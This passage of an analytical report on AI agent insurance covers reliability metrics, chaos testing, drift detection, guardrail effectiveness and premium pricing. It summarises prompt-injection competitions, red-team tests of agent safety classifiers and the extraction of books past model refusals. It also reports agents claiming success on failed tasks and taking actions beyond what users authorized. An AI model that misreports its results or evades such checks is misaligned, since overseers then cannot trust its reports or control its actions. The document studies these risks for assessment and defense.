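Proeve adds that the measured rate of invented answers depends on the test set, the evaluator, the model version and the business. He also shares the concern about AIUC's conflict of interest and extends it to Armilla, which insures systems it evaluates. An outside evaluator would help, but it would also struggle to connect test failures to claims.

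Despite these problems, an insurer may have nothing better than test results. Proeve reports that much of the market adds AI cover to ordinary technology policies and prices it on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, without evaluating the AI. A rough test could improve on this pricing if it picks up differences those facts miss. Trout and colleagues suggest treating evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data", a temporary substitute for a claims record. They compare such evaluations to the practice in cyber insurance of hiring security experts to try to break into a company's systems.

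Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, says the company can project the probability that a model will fail, so it doesn't need years of claims data (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*). *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, also written for Armilla, adds that using test results to set prices and terms rewards companies for preventing failures (Dawson and Wahl, 2026). Armilla sells this kind of underwriting and has not published a comparison of its projections with its claims data.

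Insurers could start checking their forecasts by counting failures, without waiting for many claims. Suppose an insurer predicts a failure rate of 0.05% before the policy begins, and the company handles a million tasks over the next year. If 1% of failures lead to claims, the insurer should expect about 500 failures but only five claims. With complete records of the failures, it could estimate the failure rate with a typical error of about 4%, compared with 45% for the claims rate. If the observed failure rate were 0.2%, the insurer would know that its test had missed something, well before it could learn this from claims.

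## How can robustness and consistency be measured?

An average failure rate doesn't show how failures are distributed. Suppose two airlines want to insure customer-service agents that each handle 90% of requests correctly. At the first airline, every request has a 10% chance of failing, regardless of how the agent handled the same request before. At the second, 10% of requests concern tickets bought with points, and the agent fails on all of these and no others.

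If a tester runs each request eight times, the first agent succeeds all eight times on only 43% of requests (0.9⁸), while the second does so on 90%. A test that ran each request once would give both agents the same score.

The second airline's insurer can exclude points tickets, or require staff to handle them, and then expect almost no losses. The first airline's insurer has no such group of requests to exclude, but the airline could run each request three times and use the majority answer, which would cut the failure rate to 2.8% if the failures are independent. This would triple the cost, and it doesn't work for payments and other actions that the agent can't safely repeat.

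The second agent may be more dangerous until someone finds the pattern in its failures. It gives a wrong answer to every customer who asks about points, so a single fault could produce many similar claims. If questions about points grow from 10% to 20% of requests, the second agent's failure rate doubles, while the first agent's stays the same.

### Four properties and their measures

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four properties that engineers already measure in aircraft, cars and nuclear plants. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

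| Property | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Do results hold when the wording, tools or data formats change? | Accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its results? | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where success is 1 and failure is 0 |
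| Safety | How much harm do failures cause? | 1 minus (share of tasks that break a rule × average severity) |

The first airline's agent has a true consistency score of 0.64, and the second airline's agent has a score of 1. With only five runs per task, the first agent would score about 0.71 on average, because small samples make an agent look more consistent than it is.

This measure also gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers run, an agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while one with 66.5% accuracy scored 0.69. An insurer should therefore prefer pass^k, the chance that k runs of a task all succeed. For example, if five of six runs succeed, pass^4 is estimated as one in three, the chance that four runs picked at random from the six were all successes.

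Repeated runs provide little information about tasks outside the test, so the confidence bounds have to allow for variation between tasks as well as between attempts, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) argues. Running 100 tasks ten times measures consistency better than running 1,000 tasks once, but gives a less precise estimate of average performance.

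To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues reword an agent's instructions ("end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription"), rename tools and reformat data, and make some tools fail. They then divide the agent's accuracy under these changes by its original accuracy. This ratio can understate the effect on an insurer. An agent whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% scores 0.89, but its failure rate has tripled from 5% to 15%, so an underwriter should ask for the failure rates with and without the changes.

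A different weakness of the predictability measure is that an agent can score well even if its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which requests to check. Suppose the first airline's agent reports 90% confidence on every request. Its confidence is right on average, and it scores 0.91, better than any of the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker, but its confidence is the same whether it handles a request correctly or not.

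The AUC is more useful here because it measures how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. On the tracker it ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of requests, and staff review the fifth of requests with the lowest confidence and correct every failure among them. The failure rate drops to 2% if those requests contain 80% of the failures, but only to 8% if confidence is uninformative.

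The safety measure uses severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. Insured losses vary far more. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. An insurer should replace the weights with dollar amounts and look at the worst cases separately. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

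### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each agent on every task five times, then tested it with five rewordings of the task, changed data formats, and tool errors injected with a probability of 20%.

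Accuracy rose steadily over those 24 months, but reliability improved only slightly. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In the airline tasks, the most common rule violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which an insurer might well have to pay for.

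The way the researchers built the score may explain part of the flat trend. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and even the weakest agent got 0.84 on it, which left little room for improvement. The tests also cover only two kinds of work. The researchers dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of errors, and found that agents could find some of the GAIA answers in a file or online.

The tracker has no models from the second half of 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November, tested 18 models, most of them from that period. The test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They are divided into 136 groups of four similar questions, and each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each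 of the four questions in a group four times.

| Model | Correct on a single run | Correct on all 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The gap between the columns is large, but it shrank quickly. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, single-run failures fell by about a third and failures on the strict score by more than half. Between the two Claude models, both kinds of failure fell by about half. The strict scores have margins of error of roughly four to eight points, but on this test reliability seems to have improved as fast as accuracy. That doesn't overturn Princeton's finding, because these models answered single questions without tools, while Princeton's agents had to complete multi-step tasks.

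The failure rates are also higher than in ordinary use because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

On average, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Real models therefore resemble a mixture of the two airlines' agents.

Excluding the fixed failures would be harder here than in the airline example. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had only one troublesome question out of four, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. An insurer could hardly write an exclusion that covers that one question but not the other three. A broader limit on tasks that involve images might work better, since about 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture.

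Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of a spatial puzzle. A company that uses one provider's model to check another's may get less protection than it expects, and an insurer may find the same mistake at customers that use different providers.

Agents do much worse when their environment is messier than a benchmark's. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested agents on tasks in simulated apps, then repeated the tasks with up to four hazards added. The average pass rate across 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the original tasks (96.6% versus 90.8%) but lower after the hazards were added (56.0% versus 72.5%).

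The most damaging hazard, worse than a deliberate attack, was an ordinary message from someone with no authority to change the task. For example, a user asks the agent to set a particular password, and one of the user's contacts emails to suggest another. On average, this hazard alone made the models fail 42% of the tasks they had passed.

In another hazard, a tool returned an error that did not show whether an action had gone through. An agent that tries again might pay a bill twice. The hazard barely affected Claude Fable 5.1 (96.6% to 96.2%) or GPT-6 Astra (90.8% to 91.0%), but DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 58.6% to 38.3%. The strongest models seem to handle technical errors well but still follow instructions from the wrong people. Lia and Roy Dipta designed the hazards themselves, so these drops may be larger or smaller at a real company.

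### Breaking a system on purpose

Fault injection, or chaos testing, means deliberately causing faults to see how a system responds. Netflix popularized the method with a tool that randomly shut down the company's servers. Fault injection is especially useful when several agents work together, because communication between them can fail even if each agent works properly. Trout and colleagues suggest corrupting one agent's output and checking whether the other agents contain the error or spread it.

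A tester runs each task normally, then repeats it with one planted fault and everything else unchanged. *MA-Mesh* (2026) describes three kinds of fault: shutting down an agent mid-task, garbling its instructions and corrupting the messages between agents. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses ten types, including slow tools, tasks sent to the wrong agent and bypassed guardrails.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks, including office work and software repairs. They successfully applied 15,882 faults, and 80.2% of those runs failed, although some would have failed anyway. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the system carried on with no immediate sign of trouble.

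The silent share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing, whereas a message that never arrived usually caused a visible problem. In one run, the agent responsible for checking a message accepted it even though three required pieces of evidence were missing. *AgentChaos* (2026) similarly reports that shortened and empty replies spread silently, and that diagnosis was correct for only 4.3% of the shortened ones.

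These results look much worse than Princeton's, where agents kept between 81% and 100% of their accuracy when tools failed. The type of fault probably explains much of the difference. The Princeton team injected errors such as timeouts, which an agent can notice and retry, while many of the faults in Zhou's tests removed or changed information without causing an error. An applicant that tests its agent only with timeouts could therefore make it look much more robust than it is.

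The arrangement of the agents affected success more than the choice of model did. In two of the three arrangements, the evidence reached the final decision by a single route, and only about 3% of faulted runs succeeded. In the third, which had a second route, 53.0% succeeded. In a matched comparison, switching to the third arrangement rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%. An underwriter should ask for a diagram of how the agents pass information to one another.

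The experiment favored the third arrangement because the researchers often damaged one route and left an intact copy on the other. Zhou and colleagues found that this protection fails when the same fault reaches both routes. The study used DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, so the choice of model might matter more in a comparison that included a leading model.

To estimate a claims rate from the failure rate in a chaos test, an insurer also needs to know how often the injected faults happen naturally, because the tester decides how many to inject. The applicant's error logs are probably the best source. Without them, a tester can borrow the approach of *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which bases its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 software projects that connect models to tools. The mix includes both permanent and intermittent faults, as would occur in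 practice.

### What does graceful failure look like?

A system fails gracefully if it detects the problem, stops before doing much damage, alerts someone and recovers quickly, all of which a tester can measure. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends running fault-injection tests at least monthly. For each type of fault, the company should write down in advance which backup takes over, how much worse the service may get and how long recovery may take.

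*The Intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026) gives the example of testing a banking agent. The tester delays the agent's calls to the bank's systems by five seconds while the agent handles many requests at once. The system fails the test if a user receives a timeout message and the bank does not process the transaction. An insurer should worry at least as much about the case where the bank makes the payment but the user sees a timeout and pays again. To catch both failures, the tester has to compare the agent's logs with the bank's.

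An insurer could set limits like these for a refund agent. The numbers are illustrative, and the right ones depend on the amounts at stake.

| Measure | Possible limit |
|---|---|
| Failures without an alert | 2% of failures |
| Failed tasks that the agent reports as successful | 1% of failed tasks |
| Duplicate payments | None in 1,000 injected errors |
| Money paid out wrongly before the agent stops | $500 per fault |
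| Time until a person takes over | 5 minutes |
| Time until the agent works normally again | 1 hour |

Current agents are nowhere near the second limit. When agents failed in Lia and Roy Dipta's clean tests, they reported success in their final message 81% of the time on average, and this rose to 88% with all the hazards present. A company that relies on its agent's reports would miss most of these failures, so it needs a separate check, such as reading the account balance after a payment.

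Better alerts can reduce losses even if failures remain just as common. Suppose damaged messages cause 1,000 failures a year. Staff fix the failures that trigger an alert at little cost, but each one that doesn't costs the company $500. Cutting the share of failures without an alert from 20% to 2% would reduce the annual loss from them from $100,000 to $10,000.

### When does an old score expire?

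These scores all describe a system on the day of the test. Drift can make them wrong if customers start asking different questions, the model changes, or someone alters the tools and data around it.

The model a company uses may change without the company choosing it. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash before Kelly and colleagues could test it, and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company can also change performance a lot without switching models. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and lowering it saves money. With this setting on low, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the strict 16-run measure fell from 67.6% to 35.3%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's fell from 80.5% to 63.1%.

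A control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s, can detect drift in a system's performance during real use. Suppose an agent normally fails 2% of tasks, and staff check a random 500 tasks each week. They should find about ten failures on average, with a standard deviation of about three. The usual alarm limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 20 or more failures in a week in this case. Chance alone would set off this alarm about once every six years.

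If the failure rate doubles to 4%, the chart has about a 53% chance of raising an alarm each week, so it will usually raise one within two weeks. If the rate rises only to 3%, the alarm will take about eight weeks on average. A chart that adds up the excess failures from week to week would detect this smaller change sooner.

A control chart detects a problem only after failures have begun to reach customers. To catch a bad update earlier, a company can keep a fixed retest set, which is a set of tasks that it reruns before every release. Because the tasks stay the same, a small change is easier to see. Suppose that after an update, 30 tasks that used to succeed now fail, and 10 that used to fail now succeed. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time.

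The retest set can't detect a change in what customers ask, so the company still needs the control chart. It should also keep the tasks secret and replace some of them regularly, or its developers may end up tuning the agent to the test.

If the company's contract requires the model provider to announce changes, the company can use those notices to decide when to retest. Some changes come without notice, so the company should also record which model version produced each response and rerun a small part of the retest set every day.

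Not every change should void an old score, or companies would have to retest constantly. A reasonable set of rules might be:

| Change | Effect on the old score |
|---|---|
| New model version, including an automatic replacement | Void until a full retest |
| Less reasoning effort | Void until a full retest |
| New arrangement of agents | Void until a full retest, even with the same model |
| New tool or permission | Void for every task that could use it |
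| Reworded instructions or renamed data fields | Valid if the fixed retest set shows no decline |
| Different mix of familiar tasks | Recalculate the average with the new mix |
| New type of task or new language | No score for the new work until someone tests it |

The policy also has to cover the time between a change and the retest. If cover stopped immediately, a company could lose its protection because its provider retired a model overnight. The insurer could instead continue cover for perhaps 30 days with a lower limit and require a person to approve the agent's most expensive actions until the new results arrive.

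## How can the effectiveness of guardrails be measured?

One guardrail an insurer may want is human approval of an agent's most expensive actions. Filters are another kind, which check a model's inputs or outputs and block whatever looks harmful. Limits on tools and permissions prevent the agent from taking some actions, whatever the model outputs. Once a failure has begun, shutdown stops the agent and rollback restores the last good version of the software or data.

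Trout and colleagues advise underwriters to ask about these safeguards, but a company can have a guardrail that does very little. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for approval before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started with these requests turned off, and nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. A company whose developers worked this way could still truthfully tell its insurer that its coding agent has an approval step.

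### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | How a company could flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of harmful requests or actions that the guardrail stops | Test it on obvious cases |
| False-alarm rate | Share of legitimate requests or actions that it stops | Test it on short, simple requests |
| Coverage | Share of all activity that passes through it | Leave out agents that nobody registered |
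| Time to respond | Time from the first harmful action until the harm stops | Start the clock at the alarm |

The share of harmful actions a guardrail stops is its coverage (the share it checks) multiplied by its detection rate (the share of those it catches). A filter that checks 80% of harmful actions and catches 95% of those stops only 76% overall. Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier (an AI model that allows or blocks actions) replaces the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits to files within the project skip the classifier. That is reasonable, since developers can usually undo such edits, but the classifier's detection rate doesn't apply to these actions.

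Response time matters most for shutdowns because, unlike filters, they act while harm is already occurring. A company can measure it by running a timed shutdown drill on a test account. It can also add an automatic stop. For example, Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Permission limits need a different test, in which someone attempts the forbidden action by every available route. A limit should hold every time, so one successful attempt means it is broken or can be bypassed.

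### One filter, then two

Suppose a company's AI system receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter with a 95% detection rate stops 950 of these and lets 50 through. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate requests. Only about 9% of its 10,940 alarms are therefore correct.

That 9% depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. If half of the requests in a test set were harmful, 99% of the same filter's alarms would be correct. An underwriter should ask for the detection and false-alarm rates separately, then combine them with the rate of harmful requests in the applicant's own traffic to work out what share of alarms would be correct.

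A second filter that catches 90% of the remaining 50 harmful requests would leave five. But if it misses the same requests as the first filter, all 50 still get through, even if its detection rate is excellent when tested alone.

Anthropic's data can be used to check how much two real layers overlap. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Of the 116 that the classifier missed, the testers caught six. If the two layers had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

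A company can measure this overlap by running the same cases through each layer separately and counting the cases that both miss. Multiplying the layers' miss rates, as in the calculation that left five requests, is safe only if the result roughly matches the measured overlap.

### When false alarms turn a guardrail off

In the example with one filter, staff who check the alarms find about ten false ones for every real one. At two minutes each, the checks take 365 hours, and thousands of customers have had a legitimate request refused. The company therefore has good reason to loosen the filter or switch it off. If the company switches it off, 1,000 harmful requests get through instead of 50, and an insurer that priced the policy on a 95% detection rate is covering 20 times as many as it assumed.

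Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce false alarms in auto mode's classifier. The fast, cautious first stage blocked 8.5% of actions in ordinary use and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reviews whatever the first stage flags. With both stages, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%.

If a developer's agent takes 1,000 harmless actions a day, the stricter version would raise 85 false alarms and the other would raise four. The stricter version would stop more dangerous actions only if developers left it on more than about 89% of the time (83% divided by 93.4%). How disruptive each false alarm is also matters. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer one without stopping, so users have less reason to turn the classifier off.

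The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It also applies to one kind of failure, in which an agent goes beyond what its user authorized. The same classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. An insurer should therefore ask for a detection rate for each kind of loss that the policy covers.

### Do people read what they approve?

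The easiest way to measure human approval is the override rate, the share of proposed actions that reviewers reject or change. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 3% of requests to run individual commands and 39% of the agent's plans. A low override rate can mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes or that reviewers approve everything without reading it. Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe.

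Planted errors can separate these explanations. In the study of 1,053 testers, almost everyone approved a command they should have refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The test changed only the text on the screen, so approving a dangerous command never ran it.

The testers may have been less careful than a company's own staff because they weren't working on their own code, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product against the manual approvals it wanted to replace. An insurer shouldn't assume that an applicant's reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, but it has good reason to ask for a test of those reviewers.

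A company can combine planted errors with its override rate to estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 large refunds a year and reviewers reject 150, of which 120 were actually wrong. The company also plants 100 wrong refunds, and the reviewers catch 60. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, the reviewers also caught about 60% of the real ones, so there were about 200 wrong refunds and about 80 got through. At $300 each, those 80 cost about $24,000. With only 100 planted errors, the number that got through could plausibly be from about 54 to 120.

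Because the testers' attention faded so quickly, the company should plant errors late in a shift as well as early. If reviewers do much worse after 50 approvals, asking them to approve only the more important actions could prevent more losses than asking them to approve everything.

Records from real use also favor the classifier, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, and the figures exclude unflagged sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

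### Attackers who adapt

A detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks can overstate a guardrail's effectiveness, because attackers change their methods when one fails. Developers may also have tuned the guardrail to the published set. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested each of five models on 949 cases containing planted instructions. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without an added guardrail. The researchers warn against reading this as general robustness, because in a large public competition, people who adapted their attacks succeeded against every leading model.

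*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which participants used prompt injection to try to make 13 models take harmful actions. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models date from 2025, so an insurer shouldn't apply these rates to current ones. The study is still a good example of what a red-team report should contain.

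| What to report | In the competition |
|---|---|
| Effort | 464 people made about 272,000 attempts in three weeks, for $40,000 in prizes |
| Access | Attackers saw the conversation so far and knew which action to cause, but had only one turn |
| Success rate | 8,648 successes, or 3.2% of all attempts |
| Worst outcome | No ranking by cost. In one example, an assistant hid an email about a critical deadline from its user |

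The effort matters because a determined attacker can be likely to succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. If attempts were independent, someone with a 0.5% chance per attempt would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 138 tries. At 8.5%, eight tries would be enough. Real attempts aren't independent, but successes in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

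The definition of an attempt can also change the rate. Participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted about 68,000 attacks, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to conceal the attack for it to count as a success. An insurer might have to pay for a harmful action that the agent openly reported, so the success rate is probably too low for its purposes. However, the participants' access made the rate higher than it would be for real attackers, who usually know less about their target.

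In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates ignore such differences. A comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate the same thing, which requires the same kinds of attack, the same definition of success and the same rule for counting repeated tries. For example, if 1% of independent attempts succeed, a red team that counts each attempt separately could report a 1% success rate, while one that counts a goal as reached if any of 100 attempts succeeds could report 63%. The judge that decides which attacks succeeded also has to be accurate. If it wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, a perfect guardrail would appear to have a 1% failure rate.

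Tests from mid-2026 show the difference between a safe system and an effective guardrail. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each.

| System | Success rate without the guardrail | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models, in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

OpenAI's guardrail stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the remaining risk was higher than for Claude with no guardrail. The Claude models resisted so many attacks by themselves that the test could hardly measure what auto mode added. An insurer needs the attack success rate with the guardrail on to set a price, and the rates with and without it to decide whether to require it.

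The zero result is also less certain than 720 clean runs suggest, because they covered only 72 different scenarios. A cautious upper bound is about 4%. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the systems in the table. OpenAI had updated its guardrail by the time Anthropic published the results.

Retesting with new attacks is a better check on whether a repair worked. Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode's classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If an applicant reports only its score on attacks it has already fixed its guardrail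 against, the insurer can't tell how well the guardrail would stop new ones.

Trout and colleagues also see red teaming as a way to estimate severity, by finding the most sensitive data or the largest payment an attacker can get from a system. Red teaming can't establish the maximum loss, because a better-funded team might do worse damage. A hard cap on payments gives a firmer limit. For other losses, the red team should report the worst outcome it achieved and the effort required, so that the insurer can judge who might repeat it.

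### One book, four models

The experiment on copyrighted texts that Trout and colleagues cite as evidence that safeguards vary is Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025, the researchers tried to make four models reproduce books that had probably been in their training data. They counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

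| Model | Refused at first? | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

The two models that refused at first had the highest and the lowest rates of extraction. An underwriter who asked each model only once would have concluded that these two had working guardrails and the other two did not. That would have been badly wrong for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused at first but had the highest rate.

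Ahmed and colleagues say their results don't support a comparison of overall risk between the models. They used different settings for each model, chosen to extract as much as possible, and each figure comes from a single run. Most of their experiments with other books extracted no more than 10%. GPT-4.1's refusals were inconsistent, so 4.0% is not an upper limit on what can be extracted from it. The models may also have memorized different amounts of the book, a difference unrelated to guardrails.

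Trout and colleagues go further and attribute the differences mostly to safeguards, although two of the study's authors also contributed to their blueprint. The effort needed to overcome the first refusal is better evidence for their view, because the researchers used the same method on both models that refused. It took 258 attempts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 for GPT-4.1, about 20 times as many. This supports pricing guardrails separately from the model's general ability, but it doesn't show how large the price difference should be.

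The study also gives a rough measure of how quickly providers respond. The researchers notified the four companies on September 9, 2025. When they checked three months later, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### Limits that hold by design

All the filters described so far have to recognize an attack, and sooner or later they will miss one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls such defenses heuristic and inherently brittle. It proposes instead that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material should be unable to trigger any harmful action, even if the attack goes undetected.

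CaMeL, a 2025 design, applies this principle by dividing the work between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program that fixes the possible steps. A second model processes the emails or web pages but has no tools, and their content never reaches the planning model. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks which data came from outside, and checks each tool call against the company's security policies.

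Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. If an attacker has hidden an instruction in the notes to email someone else, the program has no step for doing that, so the instruction doesn't affect which emails the agent sends.

CaMeL guarantees that outside data can't add a step to the program, but the data can still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes, and it can make the summary false. Keeping private data from an unauthorized recipient may require a separate policy, which the company has to write correctly. Like the rule of two, CaMeL doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, except for actions that a policy forbids.

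The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the software tracks every way outside data can affect the result. An underwriter can check these assumptions. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, report that the current software misses some indirect effects. They also found that protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents work together, because one agent can pass outside data to another as if it were a trusted instruction. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, keeps instructions and outside data apart when agents communicate.

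They measured attacks on one set of tasks and usefulness on another, with the same five models.

| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, five-model average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Change in tasks completed, five-model average | – | −21.6 points | −24.8 points |
| Change in tasks completed, two strongest models | – | −13.4 points | about −14 points |

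CaMeL agents lose usefulness mostly because they plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can open that too, whereas a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for it. The loss was smaller for stronger models, perhaps because they plan better, but even the two strongest failed at many tasks they could have completed without CaMeL.

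This drawback could lead a company to bypass the design, just as false alarms lead companies to turn off filters. If staff move one task in seven to an ordinary agent because the CaMeL agent can't finish it, the guarantee no longer covers those tasks, which may be the most complicated ones. An underwriter should ask what share of the work runs under CaMeL and what happens to the rest.

Leung and colleagues argue that agents that combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication need better controls before they need insurance. A design like CaMeL could be one of those controls. Trout and colleagues want insurers to price such designs differently from heuristic filters. Any discount should apply only to the part of the premium that covers planted instructions, since CaMeL would not stop an agent from inventing a refund policy.

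## How can the signals be combined into a price?

A discount for a guardrail has to come off some starting price, and that price may already reflect the guardrail. An insurer therefore needs a method that gives each signal one place in the calculation. Trout and colleagues propose a "schematic pricing formula":

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

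Multiplying the first three factors gives the expected loss. The next three adjust it up or down, and a value of 1 means no adjustment.

| Factor | Meaning | Signals that inform it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of a claim | Claims for similar human errors, red-team results, payment limits |
| Probability | Claims per use | Performance evaluations, past claims |
| Exposure | Uses during the policy | Usage records |
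| System | Features that affect losses in ways that are hard to measure | Autonomy, guardrails, governance, response times |
| Sector | Extra legal and financial risk in the applicant's industry | The applicant's business |
| Accumulation | The chance of losses at many customers at once | Model provider, cloud provider, shared tools |

Trout and colleagues model the system factor on property insurance in wildfire-prone areas, where underwriters adjust the price for the slope of the land, the wind and the brush near a house. The exposure factor should stop light users from subsidizing heavy ones. In the simulated portfolio that Xu and colleagues built, a single price overcharged low-exposure customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial customers by up to $55,000. These amounts depend on the asset values the researchers assumed.

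The formula has no term for expenses. If an insurer spends 30% of each premium on staff, brokers and testing, and wants a 5% profit, it has to divide the expected loss by 0.65 instead of 0.95. For an expected loss of $100,000, that raises the premium from about $105,000 to about $154,000.

### Counting each guardrail once

Guardrails can enter this formula twice. Trout and colleagues want the probability to come from tests of the customer's own system, including its guardrails, and they also want the system factor to include a discount for safeguards.

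Suppose an agent would cause eight claims per million uses without its output filter and two with it. A test with the filter on gives a rate of two. If the insurer then takes 25% off that rate because the customer has a filter, it prices the policy at 1.5 claims per million, which no evidence supports.

The customer should get a separate discount only for benefits that the test did not measure. For example, fast rollback reduces the cost of each failure but not the number of failures. It justifies a discount if the insurer based its severity estimate on companies without fast rollback. A defense against planted instructions justifies a discount if the test contained no such instructions and the policy covers the losses they cause.

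Certificates cause the same problem. An insurer that gives one discount for an AIUC-1 certificate and another for the incident plan the certificate requires counts the plan twice.

Discounts can also overlap because careful companies tend to have many controls. Five separate 10% discounts multiply to a 41% discount. If the same careful companies tend to have all five controls, the true difference in losses could be far smaller. With enough claims, an insurer can estimate the effects of all five together. Until then, it can cap the total discount.

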